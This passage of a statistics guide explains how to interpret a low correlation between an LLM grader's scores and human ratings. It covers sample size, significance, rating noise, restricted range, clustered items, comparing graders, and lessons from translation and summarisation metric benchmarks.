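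Low correlations also need the most items to measure precisely. Bonett and Wright calculated how many items give a 95% interval 0.2 wide. A Pearson correlation of 0.9 needs only 20 items, but one of 0.3 needs 320, or 334 for Spearman. Their method gives 307 for a Pearson correlation of 0.33. They give only 143 for a Kendall's tau of 0.3, but on normal data that tau corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.45, so the 143 and 320 figures describe graders of different quality.

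The first two rows of the table are rough. Bonett and Wright repeat older advice to use Fisher's interval for Pearson only with 25 items or more, and they warn about scores with many extreme values. Later work found that Fisher's method tolerates almost any departure from normality only when the two sets of scores are unrelated, although early simulations had suggested that it does so more generally. Where normality is doubtful, Bonett and Wright suggest Spearman or Kendall, whose intervals stay valid if some order-preserving transformation would make the scores normal. Grades from 1 to 5 with many ties do not strictly meet that condition either, and a simulation would show how much this matters.

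### What "significant" means

Many papers report a p-value with the correlation. It is the probability of getting a value at least as far from zero if the true correlation were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The usual test computes

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with a critical value that depends slightly on n. With 35 items, a correlation of 0.33 gives t = 2.01 against a critical value of 2.03. With 36 it gives 2.04, still against 2.03, and is significant. So one more item changes the label, although the interval barely moves.

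Wei points out that this test supports only the conclusion that the true correlation is not zero. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 grade 1,569 narrative essays by school pupils. Its scores for organisation correlated at 0.10 with each of two human raters, which is too weak for the grader to be useful for this purpose, even though p was below 0.001.

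A simple baseline is a more demanding comparison than chance. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 configurations of LLM graders on 4,501 ratings that workers gave to AI responses in their own occupations. Every configuration ordered pairs of responses better than chance, and the best had a Spearman correlation of 0.263 with the workers' ratings. But a regression that used only the words in each response, trained on 36,649 other ratings, reached 0.229.

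You can learn just as little from a result that is not significant. At 20 items, 0.33 has a p-value of about 0.16, but the confidence interval extends to 0.67, so the result doesn't show that the grader is useless. If the true correlation is 0.33, a study with 36 items has only an even chance of finding it significant. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, a guide from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, gives a rule of thumb that 8/r² items provide at least an 80% chance, which is 74 items for 0.33.

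Small studies that report only significant results will also exaggerate the correlation. With 20 items, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be significant. A grader whose true correlation is 0.33 will reach significance in about three studies out of ten, and all of those will overstate the correlation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews to collect alongside machine scores. The formula uses the squared correlation from a pilot study, so if a small pilot overestimates it, the formula will give too few reviews.

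### If 0.33 is the true value

Sampling error is a small concern in some studies. Kundu and Barbosa compared GPT-3.5's overall grades for 1,783 argumentative essays with one annotator's separate scores for word choice and found a correlation of 0.33. Fisher's 95% interval for that many essays is 0.29 to 0.37.

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variance that the two sets of scores have in common, here 0.33² = 0.11. The best straight-line prediction of human scores from the grader's scores therefore has an average squared error 11% lower than predicting the human average every time. The typical error falls by only about 6%, from 1 standard deviation of the human scores to √0.89 = 0.94, so the grader's score barely narrows down what a person would have said about one output. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to evaluation with few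 human labels, calls a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to justify using the grader at all.

A correlation of 0.33 is easier to picture as the share of pairs that the grader orders the same way people do. On normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.21, so the grader matches people on (1 + 0.21)/2 = 61% of random pairs. Random guessing would match them on 50%. A Spearman correlation of 0.33 also gives 61%.

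Many of those pairs are close calls. For pairs that people score two standard deviations apart, a grader with r = 0.33 prefers the better output 69% of the time. The formula is Φ(r × d / √[2(1 − r²)]), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Other correlations give these figures:

| Pearson's r | Variance shared | Random pairs in the right order | Pairs two standard deviations apart |
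|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 11% | 61% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% | 99.8% |

Verbal labels are less helpful. Kundu and Barbosa call correlations from 0.2 to 0.39 weak and those from 0.4 to 0.59 moderate, so 0.33 is weak on their scale. It is slightly above medium by the common rule in the MRC CBU guide, which treats 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, medium and high. With 40 items, the interval of 0.02 to 0.58 runs from very weak to moderate on Kundu and Barbosa's scale, so labelling 0.33 alone conveys more certainty than the data support. Neither scale depends on what the correlation is used for. A correlation of 0.33 might be interesting between a personality trait and salary but poor between two sets of scores for the same essays.

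### Noise in the human ratings

A person who rates the same answer twice may give it a 3 and then a 4. This noise lowers the correlation with any evaluator, even a perfect one. Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in a 1904 paper.

Treat each human rating as a stable part plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from the stable part. If the errors have nothing to do with the grader's scores, they do not change the covariance on average, but they do increase the variance of the ratings, and the variance is in the denominator of Pearson's formula. The same applies to random error in the grader's scores. The result is

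observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × grader reliability)

where the true correlation is the one between the two stable parts. If human reliability is 0.5 and the grader always returns the same score for the same output, the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed √0.5 = 0.71. An observed 0.33 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.33/0.71 = 0.47.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for one person's rating. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of qualitative data, and the reliability of individual ratings was 0.49 to 0.55 depending on the criterion.

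Averaging several raters makes the human ratings more reliable. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR/[1 + (k − 1)R]. Three raters raise 0.5 to 0.75, and the ceiling on the correlation becomes 0.87. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on representing word meaning, found single-rater reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.40 on its three sets of ratings, and 0.72 to 0.84 with eight raters. If single-rater reliability is 0.5, a grader with a true correlation of 0.47 would be expected to score 0.40 against the average of three raters, compared with 0.33 against one.

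A grader can agree better with the average of several people's ratings than those people agree with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an LLM grader's scores correlated with the average of three human ratings at 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, both higher than the agreement between pairs of annotators. The paper attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual noise. For example, if single ratings have reliability 0.5, two people correlate at 0.5. The average of three ratings has reliability 0.75, so one person correlates with the average of three others at √(0.5 × 0.75) = 0.61. The fair human benchmark for the grader's 0.557 would then be 0.61, not 0.5.

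*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this to software that grades language learners' speech. Eighty people rated the recordings, so the average fluency rating had a reliability of 0.979 and the ceiling was 0.99. A single trained rater correlated with that average at 0.621, close to the 0.60 that the formula predicts. The paper also reports 0.83 for its software after correction for noise, and warns against treating that figure as a human standard because a person achieves 0.60 to 0.62.

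Noise in the human ratings does not explain every low correlation. On the argumentative essays in Kundu and Barbosa's study, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.72, and GPT-3.5's scores correlated with the first rater's at 0.23. Taking 0.72 as the reliability of one rating and dividing by its square root raises 0.23 only to 0.27. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. When raters agree that closely, a low correlation with an automatic grader must have a cause other than noise in their ratings.

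### Objections to dividing out the noise

The corrected correlation depends on the reliability of the human ratings, which researchers often estimate on the same small set. If two people rate 40 items and their ratings correlate at 0.5, the interval around that reliability is 0.22 to 0.70. Correcting 0.33 with the two ends of that interval gives 0.70 and 0.39. The original correlation is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.58. Even if the reliability were exactly 0.5, correction would change that interval to 0.03 to 0.82, so the corrected estimate is higher but less precise.

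Underestimating reliability also inflates the corrected correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in models, had this problem with short subscales. Their estimated reliabilities were too low, so dividing by them raised the human correlations too much. Some corrected correlations can exceed 1, the maximum for a real correlation, and the paper's procedure caps these at 1.

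The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated. If tired raters and a language model both give extra credit to long answers, this shared habit raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliability raises it further. In Kundu and Barbosa's essays, the first human rater's grades correlated with length at 0.74, Llama 2's grades correlated with length at 0.66, and the two sets of grades correlated at 0.59. These figures give a correlation of only about 0.20 between the rater and Llama 2 among essays of equal length. Kundu and Barbosa suspect that better writers produce more in the time allowed, which would make length a sign of quality rather than a shared error, but the correlations alone can't show whether this is true.

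The most serious objection is that raters may be consistent about the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that had each been rated by both three experts and five crowdworkers on the same criteria. A Qwen model's coherence scores correlated at 0.568 with the experts' average and at 0.030 with the crowdworkers' average. Both averages were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers), so correcting for noise gives 0.64 and 0.03, which does not resolve the conflict.

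The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average just as badly as the model did, at 0.040, so the model did not cause the low figure. Narayanan found that the expert ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd ratings varied with the news article and not detectably with the system. The crowd ratings are therefore no use for comparing systems, however consistent they are. Narayanan does not claim that the experts are right, because the two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, so the size of a noise correction depends on whether the raters have seen each other's scores.

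A corrected correlation that estimates how well a grader would match the average of a very large panel is useful if the developer cares about that average. It should not also correct for noise in the grader's own scores. A grader whose reliability is 0.8 because its answers vary from run to run will still vary when it grades the next thousand outputs. The developer can reduce this variation by averaging several runs, but not by adjusting the correlation.

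### A narrow range of quality

A correlation falls when the outputs are all about equally good, and the size of the fall can be calculated. Suppose the relation between grader and human scores is a straight line with even scatter, and u is the standard deviation of the human scores in the annotated set divided by their standard deviation in a wider mix. Then

r in the narrow set = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

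where r on the right is the correlation in the wider mix. With half the spread, a correlation of 0.57 falls to 0.33. The grader makes errors of the same size in both sets.

The choice of summaries can also raise the correlation. One group of researchers had people annotate a random sample of summaries from a news dataset, while another group chose summaries from the same dataset to cover the full range of automatic scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, found that evaluators generally had higher correlations and narrower intervals on the second set. They suspect that a mix of good and bad summaries is easier to score, and consider the random sample closer to what evaluators score in practice.

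*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Human and LLM ratings of the models' guardedness correlated at 0.78 on a 300-item subset chosen to widen the range, but at 0.63 when the LLM ratings were averaged over all 2,500 items. The paper advises treating the higher figure as specific to the subset. Range is not the only possible cause of the difference, because the LLM graders and the people scored the same items only in the first comparison.

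Whether the wide or the narrow figure is the right one depends on the grader's job. If it has to choose between outputs of one strong model, 0.33 on such outputs is the relevant value, and 0.57 on a wider mix would overstate its performance. If it has to catch bad answers in live traffic, a test set with no bad answers understates how well it does. A developer can compare the spread of human scores in the annotated set with the spread expected in use to decide which case applies.

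Reliability depends on the range of quality in a set, so correcting a correlation for both restricted range and rating noise is risky when the figures come from different sets. Suppose the variance of true quality is 4 and the variance of rating errors is 1, which makes reliability 0.8. On outputs with half the standard deviation in true quality, its variance is 1, and reliability falls to 0.5 even though the raters are just as careful.

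Choosing which items people score, instead of drawing them at random, can make a small set more informative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) starts with synthetic labels for all the items, then picks a subset on which the grader's correlation with those labels matches its correlation over the whole collection. People score only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% compared with random selection, and the number of annotations needed by 32.5%. Fisher's interval is for randomly drawn items, so it does not describe the uncertainty of an estimate from a subset chosen this way.

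### Several items per prompt

A sample of 40 outputs often comes from far fewer prompts, such as eight prompts with five answers each. Answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores because some prompts are easier than others, so the 40 outputs are not independent pieces of evidence.

A common approximation for equal groups of m items, accurate when the true correlation is near zero, is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

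where a is the correlation between human scores of two answers to the same prompt, and b is the same quantity for the grader's scores. If both are 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 40 answers are worth about 20. The interval around 0.33 becomes −0.13 to 0.67 and the result is no longer significant. If a and b were both 1, as with five copies of each answer, the 40 would be worth 8. If either is zero, nothing is lost.

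Researchers can avoid the approximation with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, compute the correlation, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of these correlations is the 95% confidence interval. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that resampling single decisions makes the interval too narrow when decisions come in groups, and recommend resampling whole items or groups. Narayanan resampled whole news articles with all their summaries, and Lyu and Thompson resampled whole tasks.

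Which groups to redraw depends on what the result should apply to. Deutsch, Dror and Roth split one benchmark into halves that shared no systems and no articles. They computed a 95% interval for the system-level correlation on one half, checked whether it contained the other half's correlation, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they redrew only articles, the interval contained the other half's correlation 68% of the time. When they redrew both articles and systems, it did so 94% of the time, which they consider close to ideal. But the other half's correlation is also a noisy estimate, and by a normal-theory calculation, a correct 95% interval for the true value should contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. So 68% is too low, as they conclude, but at 94% the intervals are probably somewhat wider than necessary.

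Because the 40 answers are grouped by prompt, a grader that recognises easy prompts but cannot tell two answers to the same prompt apart can still get 0.33 overall. Computing the correlation within each prompt and then averaging shows whether this is happening, although each of those correlations is extremely noisy with five answers per prompt.

### Comparing two graders on the same items

Suppose a developer whose first grader correlates with human ratings at 0.33 tries a second, which reaches 0.50 on the same 40 items. Testing each correlation against zero does not show whether the two differ. With 30 items, for example, 0.33 would not be significant (p = 0.075) and 0.50 would be (p = 0.005). Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, explain that such a result does not establish a significant difference between the two correlations.

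They recommend the Williams test, which the statistician Evan Williams published in 1959. It allows for the fact that both graders scored the same items and usually agree with each other to some extent. With r₁ and r₂ for the two correlations with people, and g for the correlation between the graders,

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + g)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − g)³/4]

K = 1 − g² − r₁² − r₂² + 2g × r₁ × r₂

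If the true correlations are equal, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. If the graders correlate with each other at 0.6, K is 0.479, the numerator is 1.343 and the denominator is 1.010. So t = 1.33 and, with 37 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.19. A gap of 0.17 between two graders on 40 items could easily be chance. With the same correlations, the difference would first be significant at about 86 items.

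The test result depends heavily on g, the correlation between the graders. If g were 0.9, t would be 2.82 and p would be below 0.01, because two graders that make nearly the same errors differ mostly in what one of them gets right. If different people had rated a separate set of 40 items for each grader, the standard test would give p = 0.37. Using the same items for both graders therefore adds precision without requiring more ratings.

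Comparing many graders can also produce false positives. Ten graders make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) used the Williams test to compare evaluators of short stories, including LLM graders, and adjusted its p-values for the number of comparisons.

The Williams test often misses differences between evaluators when correlations are low. Deutsch, Dror and Roth made a worse version of ROUGE, a word-overlap formula for summaries, by scoring only a random part of each summary. The test almost never detected that the original was better, at correlations of about 0.6 over systems and 0.3 over single summaries. They then took 231 pairs of translation evaluators with an average correlation of about 0.9. The test had found a significant difference in 81 pairs, but it found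 one in only three pairs after they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6. Fisher's scale explains much of this, because the distance from 0.90 to 0.95 on that scale is 0.36, while the distance from 0.33 to 0.38 is 0.06.

The Williams test also assumes normally distributed data. Deutsch, Dror and Roth prefer a permutation test, which puts both evaluators' scores on a common scale, randomly swaps the two scores for individual outputs, and counts how often the swapped data give a difference at least as large as the real one. In their experiments, it detected the weakened version of ROUGE more often than the Williams test did.

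### What to check first

When a correlation is low, the number of independent items is the first thing to check, because it is easy to check and the answer can make later checks pointless. If 40 answers from eight prompts are worth about 20 independent ones, the interval around 0.33 runs from −0.13 to 0.67, which is consistent with both a useless grader and a fairly good one. The developer then needs more items before correcting the correlation for noise or replacing the grader, since the low value may be due to chance.

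Rating more items is usually a better use of a budget than collecting more ratings per item. Suppose the true correlation is 0.47, a single rating has reliability 0.5, and the budget covers 120 ratings. Three ratings on each of 40 items should give an observed correlation of 0.40, which is 2.6 standard errors from zero on Fisher's scale. One rating on each of 120 items should give only 0.33, but this is 3.7 standard errors from zero. The interval corrected for rating reliability is also narrower with 120 items, at 0.23 to 0.68 compared with 0.12 to 0.73. Reliability can't be estimated from one rating per item, so a second rater should score at least some of the items.

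Once the confidence interval is narrow enough for the correlation to be worth explaining, the next thing to check is the spread of the human scores, which takes only a histogram. If the set has much less variety than the outputs the grader will be used on, it needs different items. Measuring the raters' reliability on that set would mostly confirm that its items are hard to tell apart.

The next thing to check is the reliability of the human ratings. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3 or less, the rubric may be too vague for anyone to apply, and rewriting it could help both the people and the grader. If they agree well, the remaining question about the human ratings is whether they came from the right people. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers disagreed, for example, and a second panel rating a few dozen of the same items would expose a disagreement of that size.

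Only then can the low value be attributed mainly to the grader. The next step is to check how well simpler measures correlate with the human ratings, starting with output length. If length alone also reaches 0.33, the grader may have contributed nothing.

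## What simulations show about the two coefficients at small n

Fisher's interval for r assumes normal data, but scores from people and graders are seldom normal. Simulations show how the coefficients behave on other data. A researcher chooses a population with a known correlation, draws thousands of samples of, say, 40 items from it, and records how widely the sample correlations vary. This measures sampling error very well, but only for the chosen population. The simulations described here also draw every item independently, unlike a set with five answers to each of eight prompts.

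### Which coefficient varies less

De Winter and colleagues drew 100,000 samples at each of 25 sizes between 5 and 1,000. On normally distributed data, the standard deviation of Spearman's rho was larger than that of Pearson's r by 0.7% when the true Pearson correlation was 0.2, by 3–4% at 0.4 and by 18% at 0.8. For a grader whose correlation with human ratings is near 0.33, the choice of coefficient therefore makes almost no difference to precision on such data.

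The result reversed on exponential data, which have many low values and a long thin tail of high ones. With a true r of 0.4, the standard deviation of r was 13.5% larger than rho's at 18 items and 26% larger at 213. The few items in the tail have a large effect on r, so its value depends on which of them are in the sample. However, r was much steadier than rho on a curved relation that de Winter and colleagues built from two differently skewed variables.

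They also treated three large real data sets as populations and drew 50,000 samples from each. The table gives the average standard deviation of each coefficient over all pairs of variables.

| Population | r, 25 people | rho, 25 people | r, 200 people | rho, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | 0.121 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Personality questions, scored 1–5 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
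| Driving questions, scored 1–6, mostly 1 | 0.232 | 0.213 | 0.087 | 0.074 |

Most people answered "never" to the driving questions. The average kurtosis of these questions, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate the spread, was 12, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The advantage of Spearman's rho on these questions was 9% with 25 people and 18% with 200.

On the driving questions, rho estimated the population's Pearson correlation better than r did. With samples of 25 people, rho missed that value by 0.174 on average and r missed it by 0.190. Rho can do better only while sampling noise is larger than the gap between the two population values, which was small here (0.171 for Pearson and 0.162 for Spearman, on average). When de Winter and colleagues summed the driving questions into five scales and drew 1,000 people, r was closer, because extra data brings rho nearer to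 the population's Spearman correlation, not its Pearson correlation.

Even the better coefficient was imprecise at 25 people, since its typical error of 0.17 was as large as the correlations themselves. Adding items usually helps more than changing the coefficient. Doubling the sample cuts the standard deviation by 29%, because error shrinks with the square root of n. De Winter and colleagues mistakenly give 41%, which is how much the standard deviation grows when the sample is halved. Switching from r to rho cut the standard deviation by 8% for the average pair of driving questions at 25 people, and by 31% for the two driving questions with the highest kurtosis at 1,000 people.

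Both coefficients also come out slightly low on average. For normal data with a true r of 0.33, the formulas that de Winter and colleagues reproduce give an average r of 0.326 in samples of 40. The average rho is 0.309, against a population value of 0.317. Simulations by Zimmerman, Zumbo and Williams (2003) also found a somewhat larger bias for rho. Both biases are negligible compared with the standard error of about 0.15.

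### How many items before r settles

When r is recomputed after each new item, it swings widely at first. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) describes a questionnaire study in which the correlation between two scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274.

To find out when r stops swinging as cases are added, one simulation study drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from a normal population with a known correlation. It recomputed r in each sample at every size from 20 upwards and recorded the size after which r stayed within a "corridor of stability" around the true value. The table shows the number of cases by which 80% of the samples had settled within about 0.1 of the true value.

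| True correlation | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 252 |
| 0.3 | 212 |
| 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.7 | 65 |

"At What Sample Size Do Correlations Stabilize?" recommends about 250 cases for typical research and seldom fewer than 150. If the accepted deviation from the true correlation is doubled, a true correlation of 0.3 needs only 51 cases.

Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to define the corridor on Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in the code behind the published numbers left it in ordinary units of r. The corrected code, in nicebread's GitHub repository *corEvol*, gives both versions. On Fisher's scale, estimates take about 260 cases to settle, whatever the true correlation. Strong correlations settle sooner in the published table only because a distance of 0.1 in r is a looser criterion for them, equal to about 0.2 on Fisher's scale when r is around 0.7. The correction recommends keeping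 ordinary units, which is sensible for anyone who has to explain a correlation to colleagues.

Checking a grader takes fewer than 250 items. The corridor test requires r to stay inside the corridor at every later sample size, but a developer who rates a fixed number of items and stops needs r to be inside it only once. By Fisher's formula, about 140 items give an 80% chance of landing within 0.1 of a true correlation of 0.3. Forty items give roughly a 50% chance of landing that close when the true value is 0.33.

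Schönbrodt and Perugini also repeated the simulation with distributions shaped like those of four real variables, all test scores or grade averages. The required sample size rose by a median of 1.7%. They did not try extreme shapes, so the increase could be larger for a set where two-thirds of the answers score 1.

### Tests and intervals on skewed or tied scores

*Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (Bishara and Hittner, 2012) compared twelve ways of testing a correlation. With 20 items or more, transforming the scores to a normal shape and then computing Pearson's r usually gave the fewest false alarms and missed correlations. The transformation that did best replaces each score with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank, so the median item gets 0 and an item at the 97.5th percentile gets 1.96. With ten items or fewer and score distributions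 far from normal, a permutation test often did better. This test shuffles one column of scores many times and counts how often the shuffled scores produce a correlation at least as large as the real one.

The transformation cannot separate tied items. If 24 of 40 answers have a score of 1, all 24 get the same transformed value, so the distribution is still far from normal.

Heavy tails make Fisher's interval for r too narrow, even in large samples. For elliptical distributions, which resemble the normal but can have more extreme values, the large-sample variance of r is the normal-theory variance multiplied by kurtosis/3. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true correlation about 83% of the time at a kurtosis of 6, and about 74% of the time at 9. The multiplier does not depend on sample size, so a larger set gives a narrower interval that misses the true correlation just as often.

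Bootstrap confidence intervals are the usual alternative, but for Pearson's r they can require a lot of data. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found that the bootstrap performed acceptably if one of the two variables was normal, but needed more than 200 cases if neither was.

Rho does better with small samples and coarse grades. Ornstein and Lyhagen (2016) ran the closest simulation to a five-point rubric in *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman’s Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support*. They drew pairs from a normal population with a correlation of 0.5 and cut each variable into five categories. One variable had equal shares in each category, and the other had half its values in the lowest. This grouping lowered the population rho from 0.48 to 0.42.

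Ties did not make rho noisier. Its typical error was 0.17 at 25 items and 0.12 at 50, close to the 0.18 and 0.12 given by Bonett and Wright's formula, which assumes no ties. A bootstrap test wrongly rejected the true value in 6.0% of samples of 25 and 5.4% of samples of 50, close to the intended 5%. A test using Ornstein and Lyhagen's large-sample formula did so in 9.3% and 7.1%. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, had already found that bootstrap intervals for rho were usually at least as accurate as those from formulas.

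One of Ornstein and Lyhagen's results is hard to believe. They report that using MATLAB's built-in variance, which ignores ties, leads to rejecting the true value 62% of the time at 800 items. But in their next table, the same method rejects a false value only 46% of the time.

Two newer papers also simulate tied data. *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties* (2025) draws 5,000 samples of 30 items from normal, ordinal and zero-inflated populations (those with a large share of zeros), and compares its test statistic with the t distribution. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) simulates how often tests based on r, rho and tau give false alarms or detect a real relation in discrete data. Both concern the validity of statistical tests. None of the simulations in this section models an LLM grader, whose scores may cluster at the same end of the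 scale as the human ratings and whose items often share prompts and raters.

### Forty items with mostly low scores

Of these populations, the driving questions are the closest to an annotated set of 40 answers scored from 1 to 10, most of them 1, 2 or 3. Scaling the coefficients' standard deviations for those questions to 40 items by the square root of n gives 0.18 to 0.20 for r and about 0.17 for rho. Rho would therefore vary less, and r would need roughly 8 to 15 extra items to match it. With either coefficient, the 95% range would extend more than 0.3 on each side.

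The same reasoning applies to scores that bunch near the top, because reversing both scales changes neither coefficient. This may be the more familiar problem for graders. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, people and the grader both gave near-ceiling scores on one dimension, which left little variation to rank. The natural scores in *M-GATE* were also mostly high, but it avoided this problem by balancing its validation sample across score bands.

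Rho's advantage on the driving questions also depends on the two population values being close, which they may not be. For example, *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on crediting individual steps of an AI system's work, has data on 172 steps from 43 runs, with many ties. The scores come from counts, not human raters. The Spearman correlation was 0.330 (95% interval 0.134 to 0.517) and the Pearson correlation was 0.736 (0.554 to 0.835). The interval for r is narrower than the one for rho in ordinary units but wider on Fisher's scale, where the widths are 0.58 for r and 0.44 for rho.

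The paper reports a difference of 0.406 between the two coefficients, with an interval of 0.202 to 0.601. These figures come from redrawing whole runs 10,000 times and computing both coefficients on each redrawn set. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is not sampling noise. More items would not close it, because the two coefficients were measuring different things. A developer can run the same check on any annotated set.

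Rho is steadier, but that doesn't make it the right choice for every job. Suppose 95% of answers are poor, with scores spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the grader matches the human score on each one. The other 5% are excellent, and people score them 10 but the grader gives them all a 2. In an unlimited sample of such answers, rho is 0.92 and r is 0.42.

A sample of 40 contains two excellent answers on average. If it contains one, and the poor answers are still evenly spread, rho is about 0.96 and r about 0.54. If it contains four, rho is 0.84 and r is 0.31. Rho changes about half as much as r, so it is steadier, and it fairly describes a grader used to rank ordinary answers. But if the grader is used to find excellent answers, it misses all of them while rho stays above 0.8, whereas the low r, though less steady, does indicate a problem.

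About one sample in eight contains no excellent answers, and both coefficients are then exactly 1. To test the grader on excellent answers, the developer should add more of them to the set and count how many the grader rates excellent.

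## What re-analyses of translation and summarisation benchmarks found

Researchers have been comparing automatic evaluators with human ratings for longest in machine translation and summarisation. Benchmarks in these fields contain human ratings of outputs from many systems, so researchers can leave out some systems, resample the articles or switch the correlation coefficient, and see how much the result changes on real scores.

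Most of the evaluators in these benchmarks are word-overlap formulas like BLEU or fairly small neural networks that predate LLM graders, so their correlations don't show how well a current model grades. But the effects of an extreme system or a small n apply to any evaluator, because they come from how researchers compute the correlation.

A large annotation effort can also produce a very small sample. In 2019, annotators for WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, typically gave 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. But only 10 to 22 systems translated each language pair, so each system-level correlation had 10 to 22 data points.

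### How WMT changed its coefficient

WMT has run a translation contest since 2006, and since 2007 its organisers have also compared automatic evaluators with human judgments of the entries. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, trace how the organisers measured the match between evaluators and people at the system level. With the two years since, the record is:

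| Years | Main system-level measure | Reason for adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman's rho | Fewer assumptions about the data than Pearson's r |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson's r | Rho ignores how far apart two systems are |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Outlying systems had too much influence on r |
| 2024–2026 | Soft pairwise accuracy | Pairwise accuracy ignores how certain each preference is |

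Rho handled near-equal systems badly, because swapping two neighbours lowers it by the same amount whether people scored them 0.1 points apart or 20. With 12 systems, one such swap lowers rho by only 0.007, but reversing a group of six close systems lowers it from 1 to 0.76. In 2013 the organisers tried to reduce this effect with "fuzzy ranks", in which a system's rank is the average over all systems that people could not reliably tell apart from it. For example, if the second, third and fourth systems are indistinguishable, all three get rank 3. In 2014 they switched to Pearson's r, and in 2015 they showed that rho was unstable when systems were similar.

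The WMT organisers kept Pearson's r as their main measure for seven years, adding the Williams test for differences between evaluators in 2016 and Kendall's tau as a supplementary analysis in 2020. In 2021 they made pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the evaluator and people order the same way, the official measure. They still reported Pearson correlations until 2024, when they replaced them with soft pairwise accuracy for systems and the tie-aware pairwise measure from *Ties Matter* for single segments. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) kept both measures in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, but in 2026 the organisers brought back a form of Pearson's r for segments.

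### Windows of four systems

The move away from Pearson's r in 2021 followed a re-analysis of the 2019 contest. The contest's organisers had reported that the best evaluators' correlations with human ratings could reach 0.9 across all systems. But in seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlations shrank as the organisers removed weaker systems, and were near zero or negative for the best four. This suggested that evaluators fail on strong systems, which are the ones researchers most need to compare.

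Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suspected that the shrinking number of systems was part of the cause. They sorted the systems by human score and computed the correlation for each group of four consecutive systems, so that n stayed the same. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was about 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 on the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system.

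Sampling theory predicts swings of this size. By Fisher's formula, an observed r of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to 0.998 on four systems, 0.53 to 0.98 on eight, and 0.67 to 0.97 on 12. In the 2019 data, correlations were steadier with larger windows but showed no consistent trend with system quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether evaluators get worse on strong systems.

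### Removing the outliers

Outlying systems had a larger effect, and it did not depend on small windows. Two of the 22 systems in the English–German contest were outliers. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 at random. Whenever the ten included the more extreme outlier, every evaluator's r was above 0.97. When they included neither outlier, r depended much more on which systems were drawn, and the newer evaluators usually did much better than BLEU.

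The next table gives r for six evaluators with and without outliers. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the human reference, and chrF compares short sequences of characters. ESIM and YiSi-1 use a neural language model to compare the translation with the reference. YiSi-2 works like YiSi-1 but compares the translation with the source sentence.

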